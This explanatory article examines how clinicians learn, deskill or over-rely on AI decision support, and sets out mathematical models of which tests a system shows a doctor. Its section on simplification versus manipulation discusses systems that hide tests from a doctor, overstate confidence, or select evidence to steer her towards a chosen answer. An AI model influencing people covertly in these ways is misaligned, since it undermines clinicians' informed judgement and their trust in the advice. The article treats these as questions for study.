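# How clinicians learn from AI recommendations in clinical decision support

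## What clinicians can learn from a system that advises them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a test to order, a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a mark on a scan. Developers have built these systems since the 1970s, at first by writing the rules by hand. Most new systems use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in past records and applies them to new patients. The clinician usually makes the final decision, and most studies test whether the advice improves it. Researchers have paid much less attention to how the advice affects the clinician, who may see thousands of recommendations over a career and learns something from them.

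An emergency doctor who uses one system for a year, with a couple of thousand patients, may get better at reading clinical evidence, such as how far a low oxygen reading should raise her estimate that a patient has pneumonia. She may also learn how often the system is right and, more usefully, for which patients, since a tool can be dependable for young adults and poor for the very old. She will probably also develop habits of attention, such as where she looks first, whether she forms her own opinion before opening the advice, and when she stops looking. These habits are hard to see while the system is running, because its advice makes up for whatever she has stopped doing. They become visible when the system goes down or she moves to a hospital that doesn't have it.

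One sort of learning can happen without the others. A doctor might learn exactly when to distrust the software without learning any medicine from it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) gives an example of a habit that persists after the software's help ends. A clinician used to stepwise prompts may keep reasoning one step at a time without them, instead of planning ahead.

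Clinicians may find it hard to learn how reliable a system is by using it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), before independent researchers had evaluated it. When researchers did, across 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Routine use had not revealed this. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so cannot judge a model's accuracy across a population.

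### Forms of advice, and the work each leaves to the doctor

When a system recommends a test, the doctor still has to interpret the result and fit it to everything else she knows. She gets plenty of practice, but only on the tests that the system picks. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, imagine a system that always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures, so that the doctor never sees oxygen saturation and never learns how much weight it deserves. (Real emergency departments measure oxygen saturation routinely, but the point holds for less common tests.)

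A suggested diagnosis takes over far more of a doctor's work than a mark on an image does. To disagree with the diagnosis responsibly, she has to work the case up herself, which the suggestion was supposed to save her from doing. When the system flags a spot on an image, she still decides whether it is a lesion, so she keeps practising that judgement, but she may stop practising the search of the rest of the image.

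Sánchez uses this difference to explain why two trials seem to conflict. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, mammography readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with standard reading. In a trial of 50 physicians working through written cases, those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a mark with little effort, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. That is plausible, but neither trial tested it, and the trials differ in almost every other way too. The GPT-4 result still makes it hard to argue that a more accurate model would have been enough, since the physicians gained little from a model that already outscored them.

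A risk label such as "high risk of sepsis" identifies a danger but not its cause, so the doctor still practises finding the cause and choosing the treatment. But she gets less practice at noticing, unprompted, that a patient is getting worse.

A system can also give an explanation without an answer. It might set out which findings favour each candidate diagnosis and which facts are missing, then leave the conclusion to the doctor. Greengrass argues that a useful explanation helps to separate the alternatives and exposes gaps in the evidence. This form of advice probably leaves the doctor the most to do, which takes time. When a system does give an answer, explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much, as Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found in their review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted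 decision-making in medicine*.

### Why feedback in medicine is poor

A doctor can learn properly from advice, whatever its form, only if she finds out who was right, and often she does not. Bowen, Chiovaro and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring current physicians’ failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians*, interviewed 38 hospital physicians about 618 patients they had taken over from a colleague. The physicians had reported back to that colleague on 17% of the patients. The previous doctor had most to learn from the 169 cases in which the physicians had changed the diagnosis or treatment plan, but in 119 of those they told that doctor nothing.

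Emergency clinicians are even less able to learn how their patients fared, because the patients leave within hours. Strauss, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, found that they kept private lists of patients to look up later. One physician carried the list in a pocket and could follow only a couple of patients per shift. The clinicians mostly heard about bad outcomes. A clinician interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* likewise described often hearing nothing unless the patient came back or the treatment failed. Such feedback misleads even when every report is true, because a doctor who hears of three failures cannot tell whether they came from ten similar decisions or three hundred.

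Doctors often confirm a disease only in the patients they select for a definitive test, so the other patients have no confirmed outcome to report. Statisticians call this problem verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it through both medicine and machine learning. If a system's risk label determines who gets the test, the patients it labels low-risk go untested, and neither the doctor nor the system's developers find out which of them had the disease.

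Treatment also makes it harder to judge a prediction by its outcome, because acting on the prediction changes what happens next. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical but plausible cases. In the first, a model predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure, staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure holds. The correct alert now looks like a false alarm, so a doctor who carefully tracks the system's accuracy will learn to trust a good system less. In the second, a model puts a group of transplant patients' chance of survival below 10%, so the hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The patients die, and the prediction appears correct.

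The problem is hardest after cardiac arrest. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, an article on predicting recovery from coma, describes Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors expect a very poor recovery and, with his family, withdraw life support. If the prognosis was mistaken, nobody will know. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), no one could know whether the patient would have recovered under continued treatment, because staff had limited life support or another fatal complication had intervened. Shen and colleagues used three to five experts per patient to estimate what would have happened, and treated these estimates as opinion.

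### Performance with the system and without it

Assisted performance is how well a clinician decides while the system is giving advice, and unassisted performance is how well the same clinician decides without the system. Three imaginary clinicians show how little we can infer about unassisted performance from assisted performance. The percentages are the share of cases each clinician gets right.

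| Clinician | Unassisted, before the system | Assisted, first month | Assisted, after a year | Unassisted, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 82% | 88% | 81% |
| B | 75% | 82% | 88% | 75% |
| C | 75% | 82% | 88% | 68% |

A hospital that records only assisted performance sees the same success in all three clinicians. Perhaps Clinician A learned by re-examining the case after each disagreement with the system, B got better at using the advice but not at medicine, and C relied on the system to examine the case. Greengrass gives a reason to expect such differences, drawn from research on learning in general. Conditions that make learning effortful can also make it last, and assistance may remove those conditions.

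C's case is an example of deskilling, in which a clinician loses a skill through lack of unassisted practice. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 article on medical expertise, summarises the usual explanation, which is that clinicians have fewer chances to repeat a task, be corrected and consolidate the skill when software takes the task over. In never-skilling, a trainee doesn't acquire a skill because the system does the work from the start. Mis-skilling means learning the system's errors as if they were correct. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) warn medical teachers of all three in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*.

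Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling need different tests. A before-and-after comparison can detect deskilling, but it would miss never-skilling. For example, it might show a trainee's unassisted accuracy rising from 50% to 60% in a year, but not that trainees without the system reached 75%. Mis-skilling should show up as clinicians making the system's characteristic errors when they work alone.

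Reliance is a separate matter. It is how far a clinician's decisions follow the advice while the system is on, and the amount of reliance is a poor guide to its quality. Suppose a system is right in 85 of 100 cases, and two doctors each override it 15 times. The first overrides it in ten cases where it is wrong, reaching the right answer in eight, and in five where it is right, so she ends with 88 correct decisions. The second overrides it in three cases where it is wrong, correcting all three, and in twelve where it is right, and ends with 76. Both followed the advice 85% of the time, but only the first comes close to calibrated reliance, which means following advice where it is likely to be right and overriding it where it is likely to be wrong.

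Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. It can cause errors of commission, in which wrong advice displaces a correct judgement, or of omission, in which the clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of omission in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unassisted to 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included a high proportion of errors in the test set, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, use the term "AI omission trust" for taking the absence of an alert as an all-clear, and propose treating it as a separate problem. They argue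 that the usual remedy for automation bias, making doctors commit to a view before they see the advice, cannot help when no advice appears, but this is so far a proposal rather than a finding.

Automation bias can affect a doctor on her first day with a system, when her skills are intact, whereas deskilling takes time. The two may well reinforce each other, because a doctor who has lost the skill is less able to notice evidence against the system's advice.

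### Today's decision and later judgement

A system's recommendation policy is the rule for what advice it shows, to whom and when. The policy that leads to the best decision for today's patient may not be the one that most improves the doctor's decisions over time. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, give the example of a doctor who suspects a bacterial infection. The system can recommend a throat culture, which is less accurate but familiar to her, or a new blood test, which is more precise but which she does not yet know how to read. The throat culture is the safer choice at first, but if the system always recommends it, she never learns to read the blood test and her patients keep getting the less accurate diagnosis. Noti and colleagues see no generally correct answer. In an emergency it may be best to work with what the doctor already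 knows, while less urgent work leaves room to teach.

The comparison with fishing omits that when a doctor learns by misreading an unfamiliar test, the harm falls on that patient while the benefit goes to others. Their interests don't always conflict, however. Clinician A improved both with the system and without it, and advice that has this effect doesn't sacrifice one patient's interests for those of others.

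### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use mathematical models to simulate a doctor treating thousands of patients and find which policy serves the patients best, an experiment no hospital could run. The results depend on the assumptions about how doctors learn. In the models of Noti and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues, a doctor who sees a test often enough eventually weighs it correctly. That assumption is optimistic, because real doctors seldom find out what happened to their patients.

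Experimenters can assign advice at random, plant errors in it and then switch it off, so experiments are the best way to establish cause and effect. Most experiments are short, and many use stored images or written cases with no patient at risk. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task. Deskilling seldom came up, and no study had systematically tracked it forward in time.

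Studies of systems in routine use follow real patients over longer periods, but other things in the hospital change during that time too. For example, after four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI, clinicians working without it found precancerous growths less often than before, but Sánchez notes that a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

Clinicians' own reports can show why they overrode a recommendation, or whether they feel uneasy without the system. These reports are weak evidence of skill, because physicians sometimes misjudge their own accuracy, as *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* notes. Researchers still rely on them heavily. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust in AI, 41 asked clinicians how much they trusted it, and six measured whether that trust was warranted.

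## Theory: choosing which tests a doctor sees when tests are independent

Noti and colleagues built a mathematical model of the choice between a familiar throat culture and a better but unfamiliar blood test. In the model, a system has better medical knowledge than the doctor, but the doctor makes the prediction. The system can influence her only by choosing which test results she sees.

### How the model works

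For each patient the doctor has to predict a number, such as the severity of an infection. The true number, y, is an average, c, plus a contribution from each of n possible tests. A test's contribution is its result, x, multiplied by its true weight, a:

y = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

All the tests are on the same scale, with an average result of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a test with a large weight (positive or negative) reveals a lot about the patient. The tests are also independent, so knowing one result doesn't help predict another. One of the main theoretical results fails when tests are correlated.

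When a patient arrives, the system picks at most k tests, where the budget k represents limits on time or money. The doctor runs only those tests. She makes her prediction using her own weights, h, which may be wrong, and assumes an average result for every test she hasn't seen. Afterwards she improves her weights only for the tests she saw. Noti and colleagues don't specify how she learns. They require only that her weight for a test moves closer to the true one as she uses the test, and gets arbitrarily close if she uses it often enough.

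The system knows the true weights, the doctor's starting weights and how fast she learns. Its aim is to make her predictions accurate, and the measure of accuracy is the average squared gap between her prediction and the truth:

error = (c − d)² + the sum of a² over the tests she doesn't see + the sum of (a − h)² over the tests she sees

Here d is the doctor's belief about the average, c. A test she doesn't see adds a² to her error, because she misses its whole contribution. A test she sees adds (a − h)², which is zero if she weighs it correctly. Showing her a test therefore replaces a² with (a − h)², and the value of showing it is the difference:

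value = a² − (a − h)² = 2ah − h²

Noti and colleagues call a² the test's informativeness and (a − h)² its divergence. Because the tests are independent, the value of a set is the sum of the values of its tests.

### Why a misread test can be worse than none

If a test's true weight is positive, showing it helps only when the doctor's weight lies between zero and twice the true weight. A doctor who gives the test some weight, but too little, still benefits from seeing it. She would do better without it if she reads a good result as bad, or if she gives the test more than twice its true weight. In the second case, she overcorrects so much that her error is larger than it would be without the test.

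Noti and colleagues illustrate this with three tests.

| Test | True weight (a) | Doctor's weight (h) | Informativeness | Divergence | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

Suppose the doctor is right about the average and the budget covers all three tests. With no tests, her error is 0.14. Tests 2 and 3 reduce it to 0.0925, the lowest error for any set of tests. Adding test 1, the most informative of the three, raises her error to 0.2525. So a system that ignored her misunderstanding and recommended every test that is useful when interpreted correctly would leave her worse off than no system.

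This trade-off between informativeness and divergence also comes up outside medicine. Many weather apps display humidity, which people know how to interpret, although the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel.

Clinicians can greatly overestimate the chance of disease after a positive test. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave written cases to 553 US primary-care practitioners, mostly doctors. One case was a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain and no risk factors. The practitioners' median estimate of her chance of cardiac ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle) after a positive exercise stress test was 70%, while the evidence supports 2% to 11%.

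Morgan and colleagues also compared each practitioner's estimates before and after a result to measure how much weight the practitioner gave it. A positive stress test multiplied the practitioners' odds of disease by a median of 21, when it should have multiplied them by between 2.0 and 2.7. On a logarithmic scale, where pieces of evidence add up as they do in the model, that is three to four times the correct weight. The comparison is rough, but it makes test 1 seem less far-fetched. The practitioners gave urine cultures about the right weight, however, and a typical practitioner gave a negative mammogram none.

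In the survey, most of the overestimation arose before any test. In a pneumonia case, the practitioners' median starting estimate was 80%, against 25% to 42% in the evidence. The closest counterpart in the model is the doctor's error about the average, (c − d)², which stays the same whatever the system shows her. So even a perfect choice of tests might leave the largest error uncorrected.

### When teaching pays for itself

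So far the doctor's weights have stayed fixed. Now suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the system shows her all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later one. If it shows only tests 2 and 3, her error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because she learns test 3's weight but never sees test 1.

After two patients, the cautious policy is still ahead, with a total error of 0.1825 against 0.2525. After the third, the cautious policy's total reaches 0.2725, and showing all three tests is better from then on. Noti and colleagues call this the trade-off between a "fixed" mindset (the cautious policy) and a "growth" mindset.

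The right choice depends on how much later patients count. The model represents this with a patience parameter, δ, between 0 and 1. The present patient has a weight of 1, the next has a weight of δ, the one after that δ², and so on.

We can work out how patient the system must be for teaching to pay. Showing test 1 adds 0.2525 − 0.0925 = 0.16 to the first patient's error and takes 0.09 off the error of each later patient. The later savings are worth 0.09 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals 0.09δ/(1 − δ). Teaching breaks even when the savings match the cost:

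0.09δ/(1 − δ) = 0.16, so 0.25δ = 0.16 and δ = 0.64

Below 0.64 the system should never show test 1, and above 0.64 it should show it from the start.

If the doctor might stop using the system at any time, patience can represent the chance that there will be another patient, rather than how much less later patients matter. A patience of 0.64 then means that she sees just under three patients on average, which is a very low threshold for a tool that she may use for years.

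Slower learning raises the bar. If a share w of the gap between the doctor's weight and the true one remains after each use, then the value of always showing a test is

a²/(1 − δ) − (a − h)²/(1 − δw²)

For a doctor who closes a tenth of the gap each time, test 1 breaks even at a patience of 0.90, or about ten patients on average. For one who closes a hundredth, the break-even point is about 90 patients. A busy emergency doctor might see 90 patients in a few weeks, so if she uses the test on most of them, teaching her is worthwhile in the model even when she learns very slowly. In practice, it is harder to tell whether she learns at all.

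Slow learning also means worse predictions for more patients. The doctor who closes a tenth of the gap each time makes worse predictions for her first five patients than she would have made without test 1, and the doctor who closes a hundredth does so for her first 51.

Teaching is also harder to justify when the system can show fewer tests. If it can show only one, teaching test 1 means leaving out test 2, which the doctor already reads perfectly. For a doctor who learns a test after using it once, this raises the break-even patience from 0.64 to 0.80.

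### Why the best policy never changes

Noti and colleagues prove that in this model the best stationary policy, which recommends the same set of tests every time, is at least as good as any other policy. Starting with familiar tests and adding difficult ones later therefore cannot beat it, and neither can teaching for a while and then stopping.

When the budget covers every test, waiting to show test 1 only delays its benefit, provided the test is worth its initial loss. If it isn't worth that loss today, it won't be tomorrow either, because the doctor learns nothing about a test she doesn't see. Once she has started to learn it, each use makes the next one more valuable, so there is no reason to stop showing it.

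When the system can show only a limited number of tests, the proof has to compare whole sets. Suppose that showing the doctor set B for one patient and set A for every patient after that is at least as good as showing A from the start. After the first patient, the doctor is better at reading the tests in B and no better at reading those that appear only in A, so if B was worth showing once, it must be worth showing again. The same argument applies to every later patient, so the system may as well keep showing B.

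The best set is also quick to find. The system scores each test by its value over all future patients, sorts the scores, and takes the top k, leaving out any that are negative. With 20 tests and a budget of five, there are 21,700 possible sets, but the system only has to compute and sort 20 scores. Repeating the calculation for each doctor would therefore be practical if each doctor's weights could be measured.

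As patience increases, meaning that later patients get more weight, the system chooses more informative tests. This is because a test's informativeness benefits every patient, while the loss from the doctor's misreading shrinks as she learns. For any two tests, the preference can switch at most once as patience rises, and only towards the more informative one. If patience is high enough, the system will show the k most informative tests, however badly the doctor reads them at first.

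Faster learning has the same effect, because it shortens the costly period. If two doctors make the same improvements in a different order, the one who makes her biggest improvements first gets a set of tests that is at least as informative, and often more so. In the model, then, a doctor benefits more from the system if she puts effort into learning early.

### If the system is wrong about the doctor or the medicine

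A real system would have to estimate both the true weights and the doctor's. Noti and colleagues find that the model tolerates some error in these estimates, because the system only picks tests and the doctor still makes the prediction. A small error in a test's estimated value matters only if it changes which tests the system picks. Even then, the tests swapped usually have similar values, so the doctor's prediction is only slightly less accurate.

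The acceptable error depends on how badly the doctor misreads the test. If the system is wrong about a true weight by e, its estimate of the test's value is off by 2e times the doctor's weight. If it is wrong about the doctor's weight by e, the estimate is off by at most 2e times the gap between her weight and the true one, plus e².

Misjudging a test's true weight can greatly increase the doctor's error. Suppose the system estimates Test 1's true weight as 0.41 when it is 0.3. The test then appears to have a small positive value, so a system designed to help only the present patient shows it, and the doctor's error rises from 0.0925 to 0.2525. To make the same mistake by misjudging the doctor, the system would have to estimate her weight as below 0.6 when it is 0.8, an error about twice as large. Developers would therefore need to be especially sure of the true weights of the tests that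 a doctor overrates most.

Once the doctor is learning, a system that is wrong about the truth misjudges both how informative the test is and how much the doctor's weighting of it still has to change. These errors partly cancel if she gives the test too little weight, but they add up if she gives it too much, as the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey did with the stress test. A mistake about how fast she learns matters much less, unless her initial weighting is far from correct.

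Throughout, the doctor learns the true weights, even from a system that has them wrong, so the model cannot represent mis-skilling.

### Simplification or manipulation?

An impatient system hides test 1 from the doctor because she would misread it. Noti and colleagues ask whether this simplifies her problem or manipulates her, and find no formal difference, since the calculation is the same either way. They suggest that our reaction depends on the stakes. Introducing a doctor to a new blood test seems reasonable, but steering her towards costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives does not.

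The stakes affect how much harm manipulation would do, but they don't settle whether it has taken place. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts based on bypassing a person's reasoning (often through hidden influence), on trickery and on pressure. It also notes that even accurate information might manipulate people if someone selects what to present, and the system chooses which tests the doctor sees.

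On the hidden-influence account, the problem is that the doctor doesn't know the system chose her tests to suit her weaknesses. On the trickery account, it is that she probably mistakes the recommended tests for the most informative ones. Telling her how the system chooses would largely answer both objections. The doctor may also be under pressure, because one reason Noti and colleagues give for her obedience is that an insurer might pay only for the tests the system selects.

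It also matters who benefits from the influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that the line between this and rational persuasion is contentious. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) highlights cases in which the influence is not transparent and the outcome favours the AI, its designers or a third party. The system in the model is designed for the same goal as the doctor's, an accurate prediction, so it falls outside those cases, but a system that an insurer had tuned to save money might be one of them.

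Leaving out a test is at least milder than giving false information. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a system that overstated its confidence. Participants did everyday tasks, such as judging which period a painting came from, then saw the system's advice and could revise their answers. Overstating confidence improved the final answers, but Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that it can mislead people and don't recommend it for practical use.

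Some laboratories have withheld results openly. Many elderly people have bacteria in their urine without any symptoms, and antibiotics don't help them, but a positive culture often leads to a prescription anyway. *Modified reporting of positive urine cultures to reduce treatment of asymptomatic bacteriuria* (Rehan, Pratt and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 100 positive cultures from Canadian care homes. Half the laboratory reports gave the usual details. The rest left out the type of bacteria and the antibiotics that would work against it, and invited the prescriber to phone for these details if she suspected an infection.

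Treatment was appropriate in 61% of cases with the shorter report and 51% with the full one, a difference that could easily be chance. Many prescribers phoned for the details. In an earlier trial with hospital patients, treatment was appropriate in 80% of cases with the shorter report and 53% with the full one. Openness removes most of the worry about manipulation, but it also lets doctors undo the policy. Rehan and colleagues point out that the shorter report doesn't change what prescribers believe about a positive culture. It is a fixed-mindset policy, so any benefit probably lasts only as long as the laboratory withholds the details.

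The model rules out telling the doctor that she is giving test 1 far too much weight, even though a system that knows both the true weight and hers could do so. She might not believe it or might not manage to correct herself, but hiding the test is harder to defend when the system could explain the problem instead.

Noti and colleagues note that when the doctor has to make a yes-or-no decision, a system might choose which tests to show her so that her prediction crosses the threshold for acting. It would then be selecting evidence to lead her to an answer already chosen, which is much closer to what most people mean by manipulation.

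### What the model leaves out

The doctor in the model always follows the system's recommendations. Real doctors skip tests they think are pointless and order others on their own initiative. They may also follow a system less if it advises them too often. *When not to help* (2025) simulates a person who becomes less engaged when advice is frequent and redundant, and who then ignores it in the difficult cases where they need it. In the simulation, 77% of decisions were correct with no advice, 85% with constant advice, and 91% when advice was withheld in familiar situations. These figures come from assumptions about people, not observations, but they raise a problem for teaching by repetition, because a doctor who sees the same recommendation for every patient may stop paying attention before she learns anything from it.

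A doctor who knew how the system worked might also second-guess it, for example by asking why test 1 never appeared. Noti and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Every test uses up one place in the budget, whether it is a blood pressure reading or a biopsy. Guan and colleagues keep this simplification in their model, but warn that differences in cost, delay and risk could change the best policy. The system could easily subtract a fixed cost per use from each test's value. But if total spending were limited, it could no longer just pick the tests with the highest scores, because two cheap tests might together be worth more than one expensive test. Risk is harder to include, because a biopsy that teaches the doctor something can also injure the patient.

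The model also counts only assisted performance. If an impatient system never shows her test 1, she keeps believing that its weight is 0.8. This does no harm while the system chooses her tests, but if the system fails, she may order test 1 herself and make a worse prediction than she would with no tests. Counting unassisted performance would include this additional benefit of teaching her, and might justify teaching at a patience below 0.64.

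The most important assumption is that practice always teaches the doctor a test's true weight. Suppose her weight for test 1 falls from 0.8 but stays at 0.65, still more than twice the true weight. Every use of the test would then make her prediction worse, so even a very patient system would have no reason to show it. A patient system would then no longer always end up with the most informative tests.

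There is some reason to worry that doctors' estimates of what a test result means may not improve with experience. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, residents, who had typically practised for a year or two, raised the odds of disease by a median factor of about 23 after a positive stress test. Attending physicians, who are fully trained, raised them by a factor of 19. Both figures should have been below three. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how any one doctor changed, and none of them had a system choosing tests for them. But the results don't look much like steady progress towards the truth, and some experiments also suggest that physicians may not learn from outcomes.

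The doctor in the model also never forgets. Her weight for a test stays the same however long she goes without seeing it, so deskilling cannot happen. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) instead assumes that skill grows with practice and decays when a person hands work over to an AI, and that people hand over more when the assisted work seems to go better than their own. In that model, two people who start with nearly the same skill can end up far apart, with one stuck at a low level. AI help can improve performance at first but leave it worse in the long run than without AI. A more capable AI can make that outcome more likely, because handing work over looks like a good idea for longer.

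## Theory: why varied recommendations teach more when tests are correlated

In the model of Noti and colleagues, a test the doctor never sees cannot mislead her, but only because the tests are independent. Real test results tend to be correlated. For example, a patient whose chest X-ray shows a lot of clouding in the lungs is likely to have less oxygen in the blood. A doctor who has seen the X-ray therefore has some idea of the oxygen level before anyone measures it, and that idea can affect her diagnosis.

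Guan and colleagues added this inference to the model, and it overturns the result that the best policy never changes. When tests are correlated, a system that always recommends the same tests can do far worse than one that varies them for a while.

### How an unseen test can mislead

If the system always recommends a chest X-ray and a blood culture for suspected pneumonia, the doctor estimates the patient's oxygen saturation from those two results. She then multiplies the estimate by the weight she thinks oxygen saturation deserves. Guan and colleagues assume that her estimate is as good as the two results allow, but her weight may still be badly wrong. In their model, she corrects her weight for a test only when she sees that test's result, so her weight for oxygen saturation stays wrong however many patients she treats.

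The rest of the model is much the same, except that Guan and colleagues add random variation in the outcome that no test could predict. This variation adds the same amount to the error under every policy, so we can ignore it in the examples.

### Two tests, one at a time

The simplest case has two tests, of which the system can show one per patient. Both have the same true weight, a, and the doctor starts by giving both a weight of zero. Their correlation, ρ, is 0 when one result reveals nothing about the other and 1 when it determines the other exactly. If she sees a result of x₁ on test 1, she should expect ρx₁ on test 2, so her prediction is (h₁ + ρh₂)x₁, where h₁ and h₂ are her weights. Her error is

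error = (1 − ρ²)a² + [(a − h₁) + ρ(a − h₂)]²

The first term is the part of test 2's result that can't be predicted from test 1. The second comes from errors in her weights, including her weight for the test she hasn't seen.

If the system always shows test 1, h₁ approaches a but h₂ stays at zero. The doctor's error then approaches (1 − ρ²)a² + ρ²a² = a², the same as if the tests were unrelated, so she gains nothing from the correlation. If the system alternates, she learns both weights and her error falls to (1 − ρ²)a².

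Alternating halves the speed at which she learns each test. Suppose a is 1, the correlation is 0.5, and each use of a test divides the gap between her weight and the true weight by 1.10, closing about a tenth of it.

| Patient | Error, always test 1 | Error, alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2nd | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| 11th | 1.53 | 1.62 |
| 17th | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| 51st | 1.01 | 0.77 |
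| Long run | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Alternating gives slightly worse predictions until the 17th patient and better ones from then on. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the later patients count. Guan and colleagues prove that alternating is the best policy when the correlation is above

ρ* = √((1 − δ)/(1 − δ/α²))

and that repeating one test is best when the correlation is below it. Here δ is the system's patience and α is the doctor's learning speed, the number by which each use of a test divides the gap (1.10 in the table). With a patience of 0.99, the threshold is √(0.01/0.182), or about 0.23. With a patience of 0.9, it is √(0.1/0.256), or about 0.62. If we read patience as the chance that there will be another patient, these values mean that the doctor sees 100 patients on average, or only ten. At a correlation of 0.5, then, the system should alternate if it expects 100 patients and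 repeat if it expects ten, which fits the crossover at the 17th.

Fast learners need variety more than slow ones do. With a patience of 0.99, the threshold is 0.10 for a doctor who learns a test after one use, and 0.58 for a doctor who closes only a hundredth of the gap each time. After using test 1 once, the slow learner still has a lot to learn about it, so seeing it again is useful in a way it no longer is for the fast learner.

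*The Linear Association of Chest Radiograph Opacification* gives some idea of how strong such correlations are in practice. Among 628 hospital patients with Covid-19, the correlation between clouding on the X-ray and oxygen saturation was −0.27 (margin of error −0.34 to −0.20). The minus sign doesn't matter, since we could measure lack of oxygen instead. Some patients were on extra oxygen, which raises saturation, and when the researchers took this into account, the correlation was −0.38. These values are near or above the threshold for the patient system and well below that for the impatient one. The comparison is rough, because the formula applies to two equally important tests that the doctor ignores at first, and few doctors ignore a chest X-ray.

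### How much worse repetition can be

In the table, repetition raises the long-run error by a third, but it can do much more damage. Guan and colleagues prove that whenever some tests are correlated and the system can't show all of them, there are cases in which even the best stationary policy is worse than the best policy overall by a factor that grows without limit as patience approaches 1.

A small version of their proof shows why. Test 1 has a true weight of 1, and the doctor weighs it correctly. Test 2 is useless, with a true weight of 0, but she believes its weight is −1. The correlation between the tests is 0.5. The system can show one test per patient, and she learns a test's true weight after using it once.

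If the system always shows test 1, she infers a result of 0.5x₁ on test 2 and subtracts it, so she predicts 0.5x₁ when the truth is x₁. Her error is 0.25 for every patient. If the system always shows test 2, she learns to give test 2 itself no weight, but she still has to guess test 1 from it, and her error is 0.75 for every patient after the first. If the system shows test 2 once and test 1 from then on, her error is 1.75 for the first patient and zero for every later patient.

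This policy catches up with always showing test 1 after seven patients. With a patience of 0.99, always showing test 1 leads to a total error of 25, 14 times as large as this policy's. With a patience of 0.999, it is 143 times as large.

Here it is useful for the system to recommend a test with no diagnostic value, only so that the doctor stops drawing conclusions from it. Hiding a test that she misreads protects her patients when tests are independent, but when tests are correlated, it can preserve the misreading and let it affect every diagnosis. Correcting the misreading makes the error for the first patient seven times as large as under the cautious policy. As in the earlier model, the system cannot tell her about her mistake directly.

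The proof also covers weak correlations, though they take longer to matter. If the correlation in the example were 0.1, the loss from always showing test 1 would be only 0.01 per patient, and the lesson would be worthwhile only for a doctor likely to see about 200 patients.

### Why the best policy eventually settles

The variation is usually temporary. Guan and colleagues prove that an optimal policy eventually settles permanently on one set of tests, as long as a single set is best in the long run. This pattern is called explore-then-commit.

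The proof begins after thousands of patients, when the doctor has almost finished learning the tests that the system still shows and her weights for the others no longer change. Each set of tests then leads to a nearly fixed error. Showing her an inferior set makes that patient's prediction worse by a definite amount, while the extra practice improves her weights by almost nothing. Replacing the inferior set with the best one would reduce the total error, so a policy that keeps showing inferior sets cannot be optimal. The optimal policy therefore settles eventually, but the proof gives only a very loose upper limit on how long that takes.

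Above the threshold, the best policy for two equal tests alternates between them forever because they tie. Once the doctor has learned both, either test leaves an error of (1 − ρ²)a², and showing the one she has seen less always teaches her slightly more. This is consistent with the result that the best policy eventually settles, because that result requires a single set to be best, which excludes ties. With two tests, any difference in the size of their true weights breaks the tie, and the policy then settles. Exact ties should almost never occur in practice, but near-ties may be common. A system might then vary its recommendations for a long time, because showing the slightly worse test adds so little error.

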